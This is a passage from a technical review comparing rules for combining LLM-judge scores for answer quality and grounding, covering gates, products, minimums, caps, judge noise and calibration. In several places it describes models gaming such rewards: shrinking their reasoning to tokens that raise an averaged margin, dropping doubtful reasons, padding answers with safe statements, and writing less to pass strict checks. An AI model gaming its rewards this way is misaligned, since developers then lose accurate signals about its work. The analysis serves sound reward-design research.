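The separate rewards give the probability of each property but not the probability that both occur together, so Wang and colleagues need the independence assumption. The assumption concerns only the verdicts on one fixed answer, so it can hold even if quality and grounding rise and fall together across answers.

For a fixed answer, the remaining uncertainty is in the judging, and the two verdicts could be linked in several ways. A judge that scores both criteria in one call may let a good impression on one carry over to the other. An ambiguous clause in the warranty may lead a reviewer to fail an answer on both. Counting completeness in both scores also links them. Separate judge calls and hiding the source from the quality judge both make independence more plausible. But a quality judge that can't see the source still gives A credit for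 its invented claim steps, even if the two verdicts are independent.

The assumption matters more for some answers than for others. Whatever the link between the verdicts, the chance that an answer is good on both criteria lies between two limits:

max(0, q + g − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ min(q, g)

The upper limit is the minimum rule, which is exact when the verdicts overlap as much as they can. The lower limit is exact when they overlap as little as they can. Where it is above zero, it equals twice the mean minus 1, so it ranks answers as the mean does. The product lies between the two limits. Choosing among the three rules can therefore mean making an assumption about how much the verdicts overlap.

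If we treat the warranty scores as probabilities, B has a 0.40 chance of being both good and grounded, and D has a 0.10 chance, however the two verdicts are linked, because their grounding is certain. A's chance is between 0.25 and 0.30, and C's is between 0.20 and 0.60, so which of them ranks higher depends on how the verdicts are linked. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the balanced answer ranks higher regardless of the link, because its chance is at least 0.80 and the lopsided answer's is at most 0.45.

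A developer can check this by asking several reviewers to pass or fail the same answer on quality and on grounding. If six of ten pass C on quality and six pass it on grounding, three or four should pass it on both if the two verdicts are independent. If the same six pass it on both, the minimum is a better estimate than the product.

A more basic problem is that q and g usually aren't probabilities. Answer A's grounding score of 0.30 is the share of its ten statements that the source supports. The chance that the source supports all ten is close to zero, so its logarithm is a very large negative number. Adding log-probabilities suits a judge that estimates the chance of passing, and someone has to check those estimates against real pass rates.

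Very low scores also cause problems for the sum of logarithms in GRPO. In a group with A, B, C and a fourth answer with q = 0.90 and g = 0.001, using the product as the reward gives advantages of +0.15 for A, +0.89 for B and +0.63 for C. Using the sum of logarithms gives +0.50, +0.63 and +0.59, because the fourth answer's very low score widens the group's spread and shrinks the differences between the other three. Raising every score below 0.05 to 0.05 before taking logarithms lowers A's advantage to +0.36. Because GRPO divides by each group's spread, the effective strength of the penalty also varies from prompt to prompt, so the match with the derivation is no longer exact.

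### Early experiments with transformed rewards

Wang and colleagues studied helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, with no source text, using small models that are now outdated. Their experiments are mainly of historical interest, but one part of the design is still useful. Besides training a model, they sampled up to 191 answers from the starting model and picked the one with the highest combined reward, which tests the combining rule without the complications of training.

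An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. In both selection and training, the sum of transformed rewards produced more wins than a weighted sum of raw rewards, even with the best of the nine weights tried for the raw sum. The answers it selected also had more similar scores on the two properties. In training, the advantage appeared even when the model had moved little from its starting point and had little chance to exploit the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the advantage to the requirement that both properties hold.

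The baseline was a sum of raw rewards with no upper limit, so these results don't show that a product beats an average of scores from 0 to 1. The transformation also helped when the researchers trained on one property alone, where there is nothing to combine. It reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The reference level mattered a good deal. In a test on helpfulness, measuring rewards from the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the results worse. Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in weighting the transformed rewards and adjust the reference levels instead. Lowering the reference for one property makes its reward flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

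In January 2025, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, proposed a similar shape based on economics. Economists often assume that the first units of a good matter greatly to a person and later ones matter less. In the version that worked best, with a threshold τ, a reward r becomes:

2 × (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

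log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

Points below the threshold count double, and points above it count for less and less. The researchers applied this weighting only to harmlessness and added the unchanged helpfulness reward. In tests with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a larger model compared the results with those from a plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the new model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%.

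Surprisingly, the double penalty for harm made the model less evasive. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it and kept the flattening, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often dodged the question. Removing the flattening made little difference. These results come from one small model and may depend on how the two reward models were scaled.

Applying the formula to grounding with a threshold of 0.9 and adding the result to q gives scores of 0.50 for B, 0.20 for D, 0.00 for C and −0.25 for A. That order is reasonable for a developer who worries most about inventions. But two points of quality still make up for one point of grounding below the threshold, so an answer with perfect quality and a grounding score of 0.70 gets 0.60 and beats B.

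### Adding a geometric mean to an average

With a product as the training reward, the model gets no credit for progress on one score if the other is zero. This is a problem early in training, when the model may rarely succeed on both criteria at once. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) address this in *RecaLLM* by using an average and a geometric mean together.

Their models answer questions about long texts. While reasoning, a model can open a marked span and copy a passage from the text into it, and the software allows only exact copies. This makes retrieval easy to check, since the training data usually identify the relevant passages. The reward is:

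R = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × average + 0.4 × smoothed geometric mean

average = (answer + retrieval) / 2

smoothed geometric mean = √((answer + 0.01) × (retrieval + 0.01)) − 0.01

The answer score measures whether the final answer is right, and the retrieval score measures how well the copied passages overlap with the relevant ones. Whitecross and Rahimi include the average so that the model still learns from an attempt that gets only one of the two right, which matters most early in training. The geometric mean favours attempts that do both well.

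With format left out and the rest of the score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a right answer with no relevant passage scores 0.30, and an attempt with 0.5 for both answer quality and grounding scores 0.50. A plain average would give both attempts 0.50, and an unsmoothed geometric mean would give the first one 0.

If q and g replace the answer and retrieval scores, the warranty answers score 0.67 for B, 0.60 for C, 0.58 for A and 0.44 for D. Giving the geometric mean half the weight is just enough to put A below C. A developer who wanted a wider gap would have to give the average less weight, probably after the model had begun to succeed on both criteria.

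Whitecross and Rahimi trained one version of their Qwen2.5-7B model with the retrieval score fixed at 1, and it averaged 65.5 over ten kinds of task, compared with 71.3 for the full method. The gap shows that rewarding retrieval helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the geometric mean, because fixing the score at 1 removes retrieval from both parts of the reward. It also removes the penalties for copying too often or in malformed spans. Losing those penalties may have mattered, since one of the largest drops, from 86.5 to 70.1, was on aggregation tasks that need no retrieval. A direct test of the geometric mean would keep the retrieval score and replace the geometric mean with more weight on the average.

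The retrieval score is also only a partial substitute for grounding, because a model can copy the right warranty clause and then misstate it. On a benchmark outside the training tasks, the trained Llama model's score rose from 77.0 to 98.2 on recall but fell from 39.2 to 31.0 on summarising. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the remaining difficulty is turning evidence into a coherent, grounded long answer.

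The retrieval score stops rising once the overlap with a relevant passage is sufficient, so the model gains nothing by copying everything. A similar cap on completeness would work well in q and could reduce the reward for padding.

### Gates on essential criteria

FACTS Grounding gates on whether a response answers the request and then scores its grounding. The gate in the table above does the reverse. For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general design in which any criterion can be part of the gate.

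Their rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones. Each criterion has a weight and a score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 is a failure and a score from 0.5 up to 1 is partial success. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes zero if one essential criterion fails, if two are only partly met, or if there is a fault such as endless repetition. High scores on additional criteria therefore cannot make up for failing an essential one.

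Labelling a criterion "essential" has a large effect on the scores. If grounding is the only essential criterion and both criteria have equal weight, A gets 0, B gets 0.70, C gets 0.60 and D gets 0.55. C passes because partial success on one essential criterion is allowed. If quality is essential too, all four answers get 0, because A fails on grounding, B and D fail on quality, and C only partly succeeds on both. A GRPO group of these four answers would then provide no learning signal, since their rewards are all equal.

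Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within a group of sampled answers to make small differences visible. If some answers are below a threshold and others above it, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the grounding scores of A, B, C and D become 0, 1, 0.43 and 1, so C fails the gate, although its original score of 0.60 would have passed. Whether an answer like C earns anything therefore depends on the other answers in its group. That may be acceptable in training, where rewards are relative anyway, but it would be a poor way to compare systems or enforce a fixed standard of grounding.

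Yu and colleagues compared their method with a reward that only checks the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before this training.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small. The rubric, the judging method, the stretching of scores and the gate all changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average on the same 15 benchmarks, so all the trained scores are probably a little too high.

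A gate is only useful if the judge detects failures. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on responses written to deserve little or no credit. It gave undeserved credit on 11.5% of criteria for responses that never stated a final answer, and on 18.0% for responses designed to fool it. These rates rose to 14.1% and 18.7% when the judge was also shown the image. Yu and colleagues suspect that the judge worked out the answer itself and credited the response with it. With a gate, one such mistake on an essential criterion can turn a reward of zero into a high one.

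### Multiplying correctness by evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) describes a smoother gate, also for questions about images. It rewards a correct answer more if the answer depends on the part of the image that contains the evidence. The paper is unrelated to the EvidenceRL method of Tamo and colleagues.

To measure this, the researchers replace the model's internal features for that region with the average of the neighbouring ones, and record how much the log-probability of the answer falls. They repeat this for three other regions of similar size. The evidence margin, m, compares the first fall with the others on a scale from −1 to 1. A margin near zero means that the region mattered no more to the answer than the rest of the image. The reward is:

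R = correctness × h(m) + 0.1 × m

h(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(m / 0.2))

The factor h is a smooth gate that rises from 0.12 at a margin of −0.2 to 0.50 at zero and 0.88 at 0.2. A correct answer that doesn't depend on the evidence therefore loses about half its credit or more. A wrong answer scores at most 0.1, however closely it depends on the evidence, because only the last term remains. That term breaks ties between wrong answers, so a group in which every answer is wrong can still produce a small training signal.

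In one example, two attempts correctly said that a car had four wheels. The first assumed the usual two at the front and two at the back. The second identified the wheels shown in the image, which were one at the front, two at the back and a spare. A reward for correctness alone would score them equally, but the gated reward gave the first 0.11 and the second 0.78.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same data with and without the evidence term. The average score over nine benchmarks was 73.8 with the term and 61.2 without it, and the lower score was slightly below the untrained model's. The gap probably overstates the effect of better grounding. With correctness alone, the score on the general benchmark MMMU fell from 66.2 to 36.0, so something went badly wrong in that run. The gains over the untrained model were also much smaller for other models, at 1.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and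 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Adding the evidence term to correctness is the more relevant comparison for choosing a combining rule. Under correctness alone, all the rewards were equal in 95% of groups. Adding the evidence term or multiplying by it reduced this to 3.5%. The two versions were also about equally good at giving different rewards to attempts with the same answer (0.535 for adding and 0.555 for multiplying). Multiplying showed less bias on yes/no questions, with a gap of 0.015 compared with 0.075 for adding. But these figures come from scoring answers, not from comparing models trained on each version, so the benefit of multiplying in training remains uncertain.

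The margin also differs from g in that it measures the answer's dependence on the source, rather than whether the source supports it. If a model answers from memory and happens to agree with the source, g is 1 even though the answer doesn't depend on the source. For a warranty, the owner only needs the claim to be supported. Dependence matters more for predicting how the model will handle an unusual warranty, because a model that answers from memory will probably give the usual terms.

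The trained model also became more likely to report missing evidence. Given a blank image and asked for the mass of a cement truck, the untrained model chose the plausible "20 tons", while the trained one replied that it couldn't determine the answer from the image. The benchmark marked that reply wrong, so a strict grounding rule can lower an answer-quality score even when the model does what its developer wants.

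When the researchers averaged the margin over the model's reasoning instead of measuring it on the final answer, the reasoning on counting tasks shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. The model could raise the average margin by leaving out connecting words. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' models could raise their faithfulness score by dropping doubtful reasons. Any gate that uses an average over text whose length the model controls has the same weakness, including a gate on the share of supported statements.

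### Thresholds, jumps and caps

The choice of threshold for a gate on g can decide the ranking. Any threshold above 0.60 produces the result in the first table. At a threshold of 0.5, C passes and ranks first with 0.60, ahead of B with 0.40. At 0.3 or below, every answer passes and A ranks first.

The same threshold also allows different numbers of errors in short and long answers. At 0.9, an answer with fewer than ten statements must have no unsupported ones, while an answer with twenty may have two. The answer from the first section with nine trivial truths and one wrong dose scores exactly 0.9, so it passes and keeps its full quality score. A model could learn to add nine safe statements for each unsupported one. A limit on the number of unsupported claims prevents this, as does a separate gate for claims that could cause harm, but either makes the gate stricter on long answers.

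At the threshold, a tiny difference in grounding has a large effect on the score. An answer with q = 0.95 scores 0 at g = 0.89 and 0.95 at g = 0.90. Some of this averages out across a thousand test questions, but one disputed verdict can decide a single answer's whole score. In training, a group of answers with grounding scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.89 gets three zeros, so the model isn't rewarded for moving towards the threshold.

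Replacing the zero with a low cap keeps some of that information. The table compares the hard gate with three softer versions. The smooth gate multiplies q by the same curve that *Evidence-RL* uses, but centres it on a grounding score of 0.9.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cap: q if g ≥ 0.9, otherwise the lower of q and 0.2 × g | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
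| Smooth gate | 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Smooth gate plus a tie-breaker of 0.1 × g | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The cap gives the order B, C, D, A. Its level determines whether an answer with some inventions ranks above a useless one. At 0.1 × g instead of 0.2 × g, C would get 0.06 and drop below D. The formula takes the lower of q and the cap so that better grounding never reduces a score. If a failing answer received 0.2 × g regardless of q, an answer with q = 0.10 would get 0.18 at g = 0.89 but only 0.10 after its grounding improved to 0.90.

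A cap can also fail to penalize a little padding. If adding an invented statement to D raises its quality to 0.20 and lowers its grounding to 0.50, D still scores 0.10. The smooth gate would reduce its score from 0.07 to almost zero.

The smooth gate has no jump, but it is half closed at its centre, so even perfectly grounded answers keep only 73% of their quality score. Moving the centre down to 0.7 raises this to 95%, but also penalises answers with a few unsupported claims less. The tie-breaker helps when every answer in a group fails, but it also rewards D more for being empty and safe. If the tie-breaker is much larger than 0.1, the reward starts to behave like a weighted sum again.

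### Matching the rule to the use

When invented details would be harmful, a sensible default for choosing one answer to show a user is to apply a hard gate, then pick the remaining answer with the highest quality score. The tie between A and C does no harm, because neither should be shown to the owner of the dishwasher. If no answer passes the gate, the system can say it has no reliable answer or refer the question to a person. Where small errors matter less, the geometric mean is a reasonable choice, and the product and the sum of logarithms would select the same answer.

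A system's average gated score depends on both how often it passes and how good its passing answers are. A system that passes half the time with a quality of 0.8 gets 0.40, the same as one that always passes with answers like B, whose quality is 0.40. Developers should therefore also report the pass rate and check whether moving the threshold changes the ranking. To avoid choosing a threshold, they can calculate the geometric mean for each answer and average the results, though readers still can't tell from one number why a system scored low.

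A model learns from differences in reward between imperfect answers, so a hard gate is the riskiest choice at the start of training. A geometric mean with an additive part, as in *RecaLLM*, or a smooth gate with a small tie-breaker lets the model learn while most of its answers still fail. The developer can then make the reward stricter as more answers pass. The sum of log-probabilities is best kept for reward models whose scores have no upper limit, or for judges whose estimated probabilities match real pass rates. For ordinary scores from 0 to 1, a product ranks answers in the same order as the sum of their logarithms, but avoids the extreme values that the sum produces when a score is near zero.

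## Judge error and unequal scales

The calculations so far treated the judge's scores as exact. But judges make mistakes, and may use the scale differently for quality and for grounding. Random mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean, while a difference in scale can make either rule rank answers almost entirely by one criterion.

### What random error does to each rule

Suppose an answer deserves 0.80 on both criteria, and the judge's errors on the two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The mean averages 0.80 over repeated judgements, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The minimum averages about 0.744, because a single negative error lowers it, but it rises only if both errors are positive. The minimum also varies more between judgements, with a standard deviation of 0.083 against 0.071 for the mean.

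The loss occurs because the minimum equals the mean minus half the gap between the two scores, and noise creates a gap even when the true scores are equal. Here the gap averages about 0.113, so the average loss is about 0.056.

Nadarajah and Kotz (2008), in *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables*, give the general formula. For true scores μ₁ and μ₂, it is:

expected minimum = μ₁Φ((μ₂ − μ₁)/θ) + μ₂Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/θ) − θφ((μ₂ − μ₁)/θ)

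θ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and ρ is their correlation. θ is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors.

The loss shrinks as the true scores move apart, because noise then changes which one is lower less often. With the same errors, it is 0.020 when the true scores differ by 0.10, 0.005 when they differ by 0.20 and 0.001 when they differ by 0.30. Noise therefore penalises balanced answers most, although the minimum is supposed to favour them. An answer with true scores of 0.80 on both criteria should beat one with 0.76 and 0.96, but with this much noise their minimums average 0.744 and 0.755, so the second answer scores higher on average.

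A larger test set doesn't fix this. Across a thousand answers, the random error in the average of the means nearly disappears, but the average of the minimums stays too low. A comparison of two systems still holds if the gap between quality and grounding is similar in both, because their averages drop by about the same amount, but it may not hold if the gap is much larger in one.

The loss also grows with the number of criteria. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* gives the expected maximum of three independent normal scores with equal means as μ + 3σ/(2√π). By symmetry, the expected minimum is the same distance below μ. A third criterion at 0.80 would therefore lower the average minimum to 0.715, and ten such criteria would lower it to about 0.65.

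The minimum loses less when the judge's errors on quality and grounding tend to go in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.5, the loss is 0.040. This doesn't make correlated errors preferable, because they make both the minimum and the mean more variable. The errors cancel less in the mean, raising its standard deviation to 0.087.

Judge error can affect training even when it is unbiased. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, so if eight sampled answers all deserve the same score, judge error alone produces advantages as large as real differences would. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that this division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. Removing it improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward, but made little difference in mathematics,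 where the reward was an exact check of whether the answer was right.

### False alarms and long answers

All-or-nothing grounding is already a minimum over statements, so judge errors build up as an answer gets longer. Suppose every sentence is supported, but the judge wrongly flags each one with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows how often such an answer passes.

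| Chance of wrongly flagging a supported sentence | 3 sentences | 8 sentences | 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% | 1% |

This is a hidden penalty on length, because a longer answer fails more often even when it contains no more errors. A model trained on such a verdict could raise its reward by writing less, even if everything it left out was true.

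The penalty also makes a failing verdict less informative. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and misses 10% of unsupported ones. If half of all eight-sentence answers are wholly faithful and the rest have one unsupported sentence, about 37% of the answers that fail are faithful, compared with 23% for three-sentence answers with the same split. A pass is still good evidence at eight sentences, since about 90% of the answers that pass are faithful.

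As with real errors, the share of supported sentences carries no such length penalty, but it is noisier for short answers, and that noise lowers the average minimum of the share and q. With 10% false alarms and q at exactly 0.90, the minimum for a faithful answer averages 0.83 for three sentences and 0.86 for eight, so the short answer now loses slightly more.

Some of the length effect that developers observe will be real. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that on one dataset, the share of a model's responses containing a hallucination rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest. Removing every link between length and failure would therefore be a mistake. Checking separate samples of flagged sentences from short and long answers by hand would show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

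### How often judges are wrong

A false-alarm rate of 10% is not pessimistic for a grounding judge. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025) tested the company's own judge prompts with GPT-4o on a public collection of 11,000 examples, and the judge rejected about 15% of the supported statements. At that rate, a faithful eight-sentence answer would pass only 27% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one may do better. Still, Zhang and colleagues measured sentence-level error rates of 10% to 29% across five open models, counting misses as well as false alarms.

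More recent judges also raise false alarms. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators and found agreement on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims. Out of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that one annotator had accepted. Many of these may have been borderline, since the judge had a strict criterion for overstatement and the annotators agreed on only 87.8% of the claims they both labelled. In *LEMON* (2026), where a judge marks the unsupported parts of an answer, the errors were overwhelmingly false alarms. Some came from the software around the judge. In one case, the judge listed a statement as unsupported and then explained that the source supported it, but the program read only the list. Such errors affected just 1.7% of flagged passages and are easy to fix.

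Scores for quality are no more dependable. Snowflake's relevance judge accepted only about 66% of correct answers, although it almost never accepted a wrong one. The wrong answers were easy to reject because the test took them from other questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a correctness judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Nearly all its errors were wrong rejections, which made up 10.8% of all cases. It rejected about 15% of the answers that people considered correct. Some of these were accurate but not specific enough, so it would probably reject some answers like B.

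The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* was instead too lenient on correctness, giving an average of 1.442 out of 2 while people gave 1.240. Its kappa for correctness was only 0.144, well below its kappa for groundedness. A developer can't assume that quality judges err in a particular direction, or that one criterion is always noisier.

These errors are often systematic, so they don't behave like the independent noise in the calculations above. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge marked down interpretations that went beyond the literal wording of a source, even where people thought the inference was sound. It also gave responses full marks for faithfulness when they repeated the source's topic without interpreting it. Averaging repeated judgements from the same judge wouldn't remove either error.

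The judges' instructions can make the two scores disagree by design. Under Snowflake's prompts, the grounding judge should give "I don't know" full marks and the relevance judge should give it zero. Truthfully admitting that the source lacks the answer therefore scores badly even if both judges follow their instructions perfectly.

### When the scores cover different ranges

Suppose a judge's quality scores are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.95, and grounding scores are independent of them and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Grounding is then the lower score for about 82% of answers, including every answer whose grounding is below 0.70. For two answers picked at random, the minimum gives the same order as grounding alone about 97% of the time.

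The mean isn't much better, since grounding accounts for 94% of its variance. Grounding's range is four times as wide as answer quality's, and variance depends on the square of the range. The mean orders about 92% of pairs the same way grounding alone does. Switching between the minimum and the mean here would change very little, and someone who tried it might wrongly conclude that the choice of rule never matters.

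Training on a sum has the same problem. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, where the one with the largest scale supplies 91.1% of the total's variance. It changes how GRPO normalises the total so that a large-scale reward has less influence on the divisor. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them.

Normalising the two scores separately suits a sum better than a minimum. A normalised score measures how an answer compares with others in its group, so an answer with g = 0.60 can get a high normalised score if the others are worse. The minimum of two normalised scores therefore no longer guarantees any particular level of grounding.

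A narrow range of scores can be the judge's fault. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges tend to crowd their scores near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher only 50.1% of the time. The range also varies by judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics, the GPT-OSS judges used most of a 10-point scale, while the Qwen judges gave scores close to 10. But a narrow range is correct if the answers are about equally good, and stretching it would then mainly enlarge noise. Labelled answers are needed to determine whether the judge is at fault or the answers are similar in quality.

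Another mismatch affects only the minimum. If a judge scores every answer's quality 0.19 too low, the means all fall by the same amount and keep their order. The order of the minimums can change, because taking the minimum compares the two scores with each other. Here, B's minimum drops from 0.40 to 0.21 while A's stays at 0.30, so A, with its invented warranty terms, now ranks above B, the correct partial answer.

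A shift of this size is realistic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the scores of 12 judges with human scores for essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and another averaged 189 below. The judges also compressed the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Correlation does not reveal a constant shift, so a judge's scores can correlate well with human scores and still be unsuitable for a minimum.

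### Why equalising the scales can make ranking worse

Rescaling criteria that have unequal scales can make each count equally, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that this usually lowered accuracy for sums of rubric scores, even with the true labels available.

The paper calls the gap that determines a criterion's influence on a sum its reward gain:

gain = average score if satisfied − average score if not satisfied

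For example, suppose a judge's quality scores average 0.75 for poor answers and 0.85 for good ones, while its grounding scores average 0.30 for poor answers and 0.90 for good ones. Going from poor to good adds 0.10 to the quality score and 0.60 to the grounding score, so grounding affects an equally weighted mean six times as much as quality does.

The researchers then split the difference in reward between any two answers, i and j, into three parts:

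Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, so it depends only on how many more criteria one answer satisfies. G is the effect of unequal gains. It shifts the difference towards the better answer if that answer satisfies the high-gain criteria and towards the worse one otherwise. E is the remaining error, which is how far individual scores are from the judge's usual scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge on the PointRubric dataset, the raw scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G shifted the difference towards the better answer and 86.44% when it shifted it towards the worse one.

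Equalising the gains makes G zero, but it also divides each criterion's errors by its gain. If the scores in the example scatter around their averages by 0.05 for quality and 0.10 for grounding, they scatter by 0.50 and about 0.17 after rescaling. Quality's errors therefore go from half the size of grounding's to about three times their size.

The table shows the percentage of groups of answers that the judge's scores put in exactly the right order. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, dual-center clipping.

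| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised with true labels | Dual-center clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Dual-center clipping pools a group's scores across all answers and criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and averages each answer's adjusted scores. This prevents a single extreme score from deciding the order of the answers. The method needs no labels and recalculates both medians for each group.

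Most of the benefit in ranking seems to come from limiting high scores. Clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, almost as many as the full method's 1,007. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench. Its score, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.32 before training to 45.83 with the raw scores and 52.24 with clipping. The two rewards differed only in the clipping, so this is good evidence that clipping helps on writing tasks with about 30 criteria.

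The paper studies sums, and its clipping method doesn't carry over to a minimum of q and g. Clipping assumes that extremely low scores are probably judge errors, but the minimum is meant to catch genuine low scores. For the four warranty answers, the method clips scores to between 0.40 and 1.00, which raises A's grounding from 0.30 to 0.40 and D's quality from 0.10 to 0.40. Under the mean, D then ties with B at 0.70, and A's lead over C grows from 0.025 to 0.075. Under the minimum, A, B and D all tie at 0.40.

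### Checking the scores before combining them

The first step is to plot the distributions of q and g for the same answers. The plots show whether one score falls mostly in a narrow range, whether many answers tie at the top, and how many answers have q and g within about 0.10 of each other. Noise lowers the minimum most when the two scores are this close.

Next, the developer can have people score a sample of answers on both criteria and use their scores to put the judge's scores on a common scale. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends keeping this sample separate from the training and final test data. One of its suggestions is isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from judge scores to human scores. If the judge gives a set of answers 0.80 for quality and people give them 0.60 on average, the calibrated score is 0.60. This corrects a judge that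 is too strict or too lenient, and unlike equalising the gains, it doesn't force a weak signal to count as much as a strong one. Converting scores to ranks isn't enough, because ranks don't show how far apart two answers are. Calibration can't separate answers that the judge scored the same.

Repeated judgements reduce random error. Averaging four independent scores for each criterion before taking the minimum halves the loss for a balanced answer, from 0.056 to 0.028, but taking the minimum in each run and then averaging the four minimums leaves it at 0.056. The first method averages judgements of one answer, so its result still describes that answer, unlike a minimum of averages over a whole test set.

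An option that takes less compute is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them, instead of taking the most likely score. This requires a model that makes those probabilities available. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this method was among the most accurate for comparing answers and had the lowest squared error. *MINT* (2026), which uses the minimum of two judge scores in training, makes each score a weighted average of three narrower ones to reduce variance. With equal weights and independent errors, that would cut the loss from 0.056 to 0.033. Errors within one judge call are probably related, so the real improvement would be smaller.

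Repeating an identical prompt may add no information about judge error. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), two runs on 20 responses returned identical scores. The wording of the scoring instruction is a separate source of error, which the paper recommends measuring by paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the responses and checklist fixed. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found that different prompts changed the scale of the scores but mostly kept their order, which is reassuring for a mean but is a reason to recalibrate a minimum whenever the prompt changes.

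Using several judges can help with errors they don't share. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges and found no statistically distinguishable difference between them on factual support, so a developer may be able to use several cheap ones. But more judges aren't always better. In *EvoLM* (2026), training with a single judge gave a model that scored 69.3%, while five ways of combining five small judges gave 66.2% to 67.7%. The test used the training judge, which may have favoured the single-judge version.

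When grounding is scored all-or-nothing, a second judge can recheck the sentences the first one flags. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag a sentence cuts false alarms to 1%, and a faithful eight-sentence answer passes 92% of the time instead of 43%. However, this also misses more inventions. If each judge catches 90% of them, both flag only 81%, so the method is a poor choice where a single invention could do serious harm.

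Anyone who publishes a minimum should also report how often quality was the lower score, how often grounding was, and how often they tied. If grounding is lower for 95% of answers, the combined score is mostly a grounding score, and readers should see the quality scores separately.

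## Testing a rule against human judgements

A developer can test combining rules by comparing their scores with people's overall ratings of the same answers, but the rule that matches best may not be the right one to keep. Overall ratings often depart from the standard the developer wants to enforce, and a rule can match them better by repeating the raters' mistakes.

Suppose an answer should pass only if the source supports every sentence. Of 100 test answers, 15 have one unsupported sentence that the raters overlooked or forgave, and the raters judged the other 85 correctly. A strict rule applied to correct sentence verdicts agrees with the raters on 85 answers. A rule that allows one unsupported sentence could agree with them on all 100 while wrongly passing 15.

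### Whether raters apply the strict rule

Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in four collections of summaries. Such benchmarks usually define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is faithful, which amounts to taking the minimum of the sentence verdicts, but most supply only one human label for the whole summary. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence against the source. They then combined the verdicts by the minimum and by the mean, and correlated both results with the human labels.

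If raters are strict and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum matches the labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. The mean must do worse, but often not by much. For summaries of M sentences, each independently faithful with probability p, its correlation r with strict labels is given by:

r² = M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

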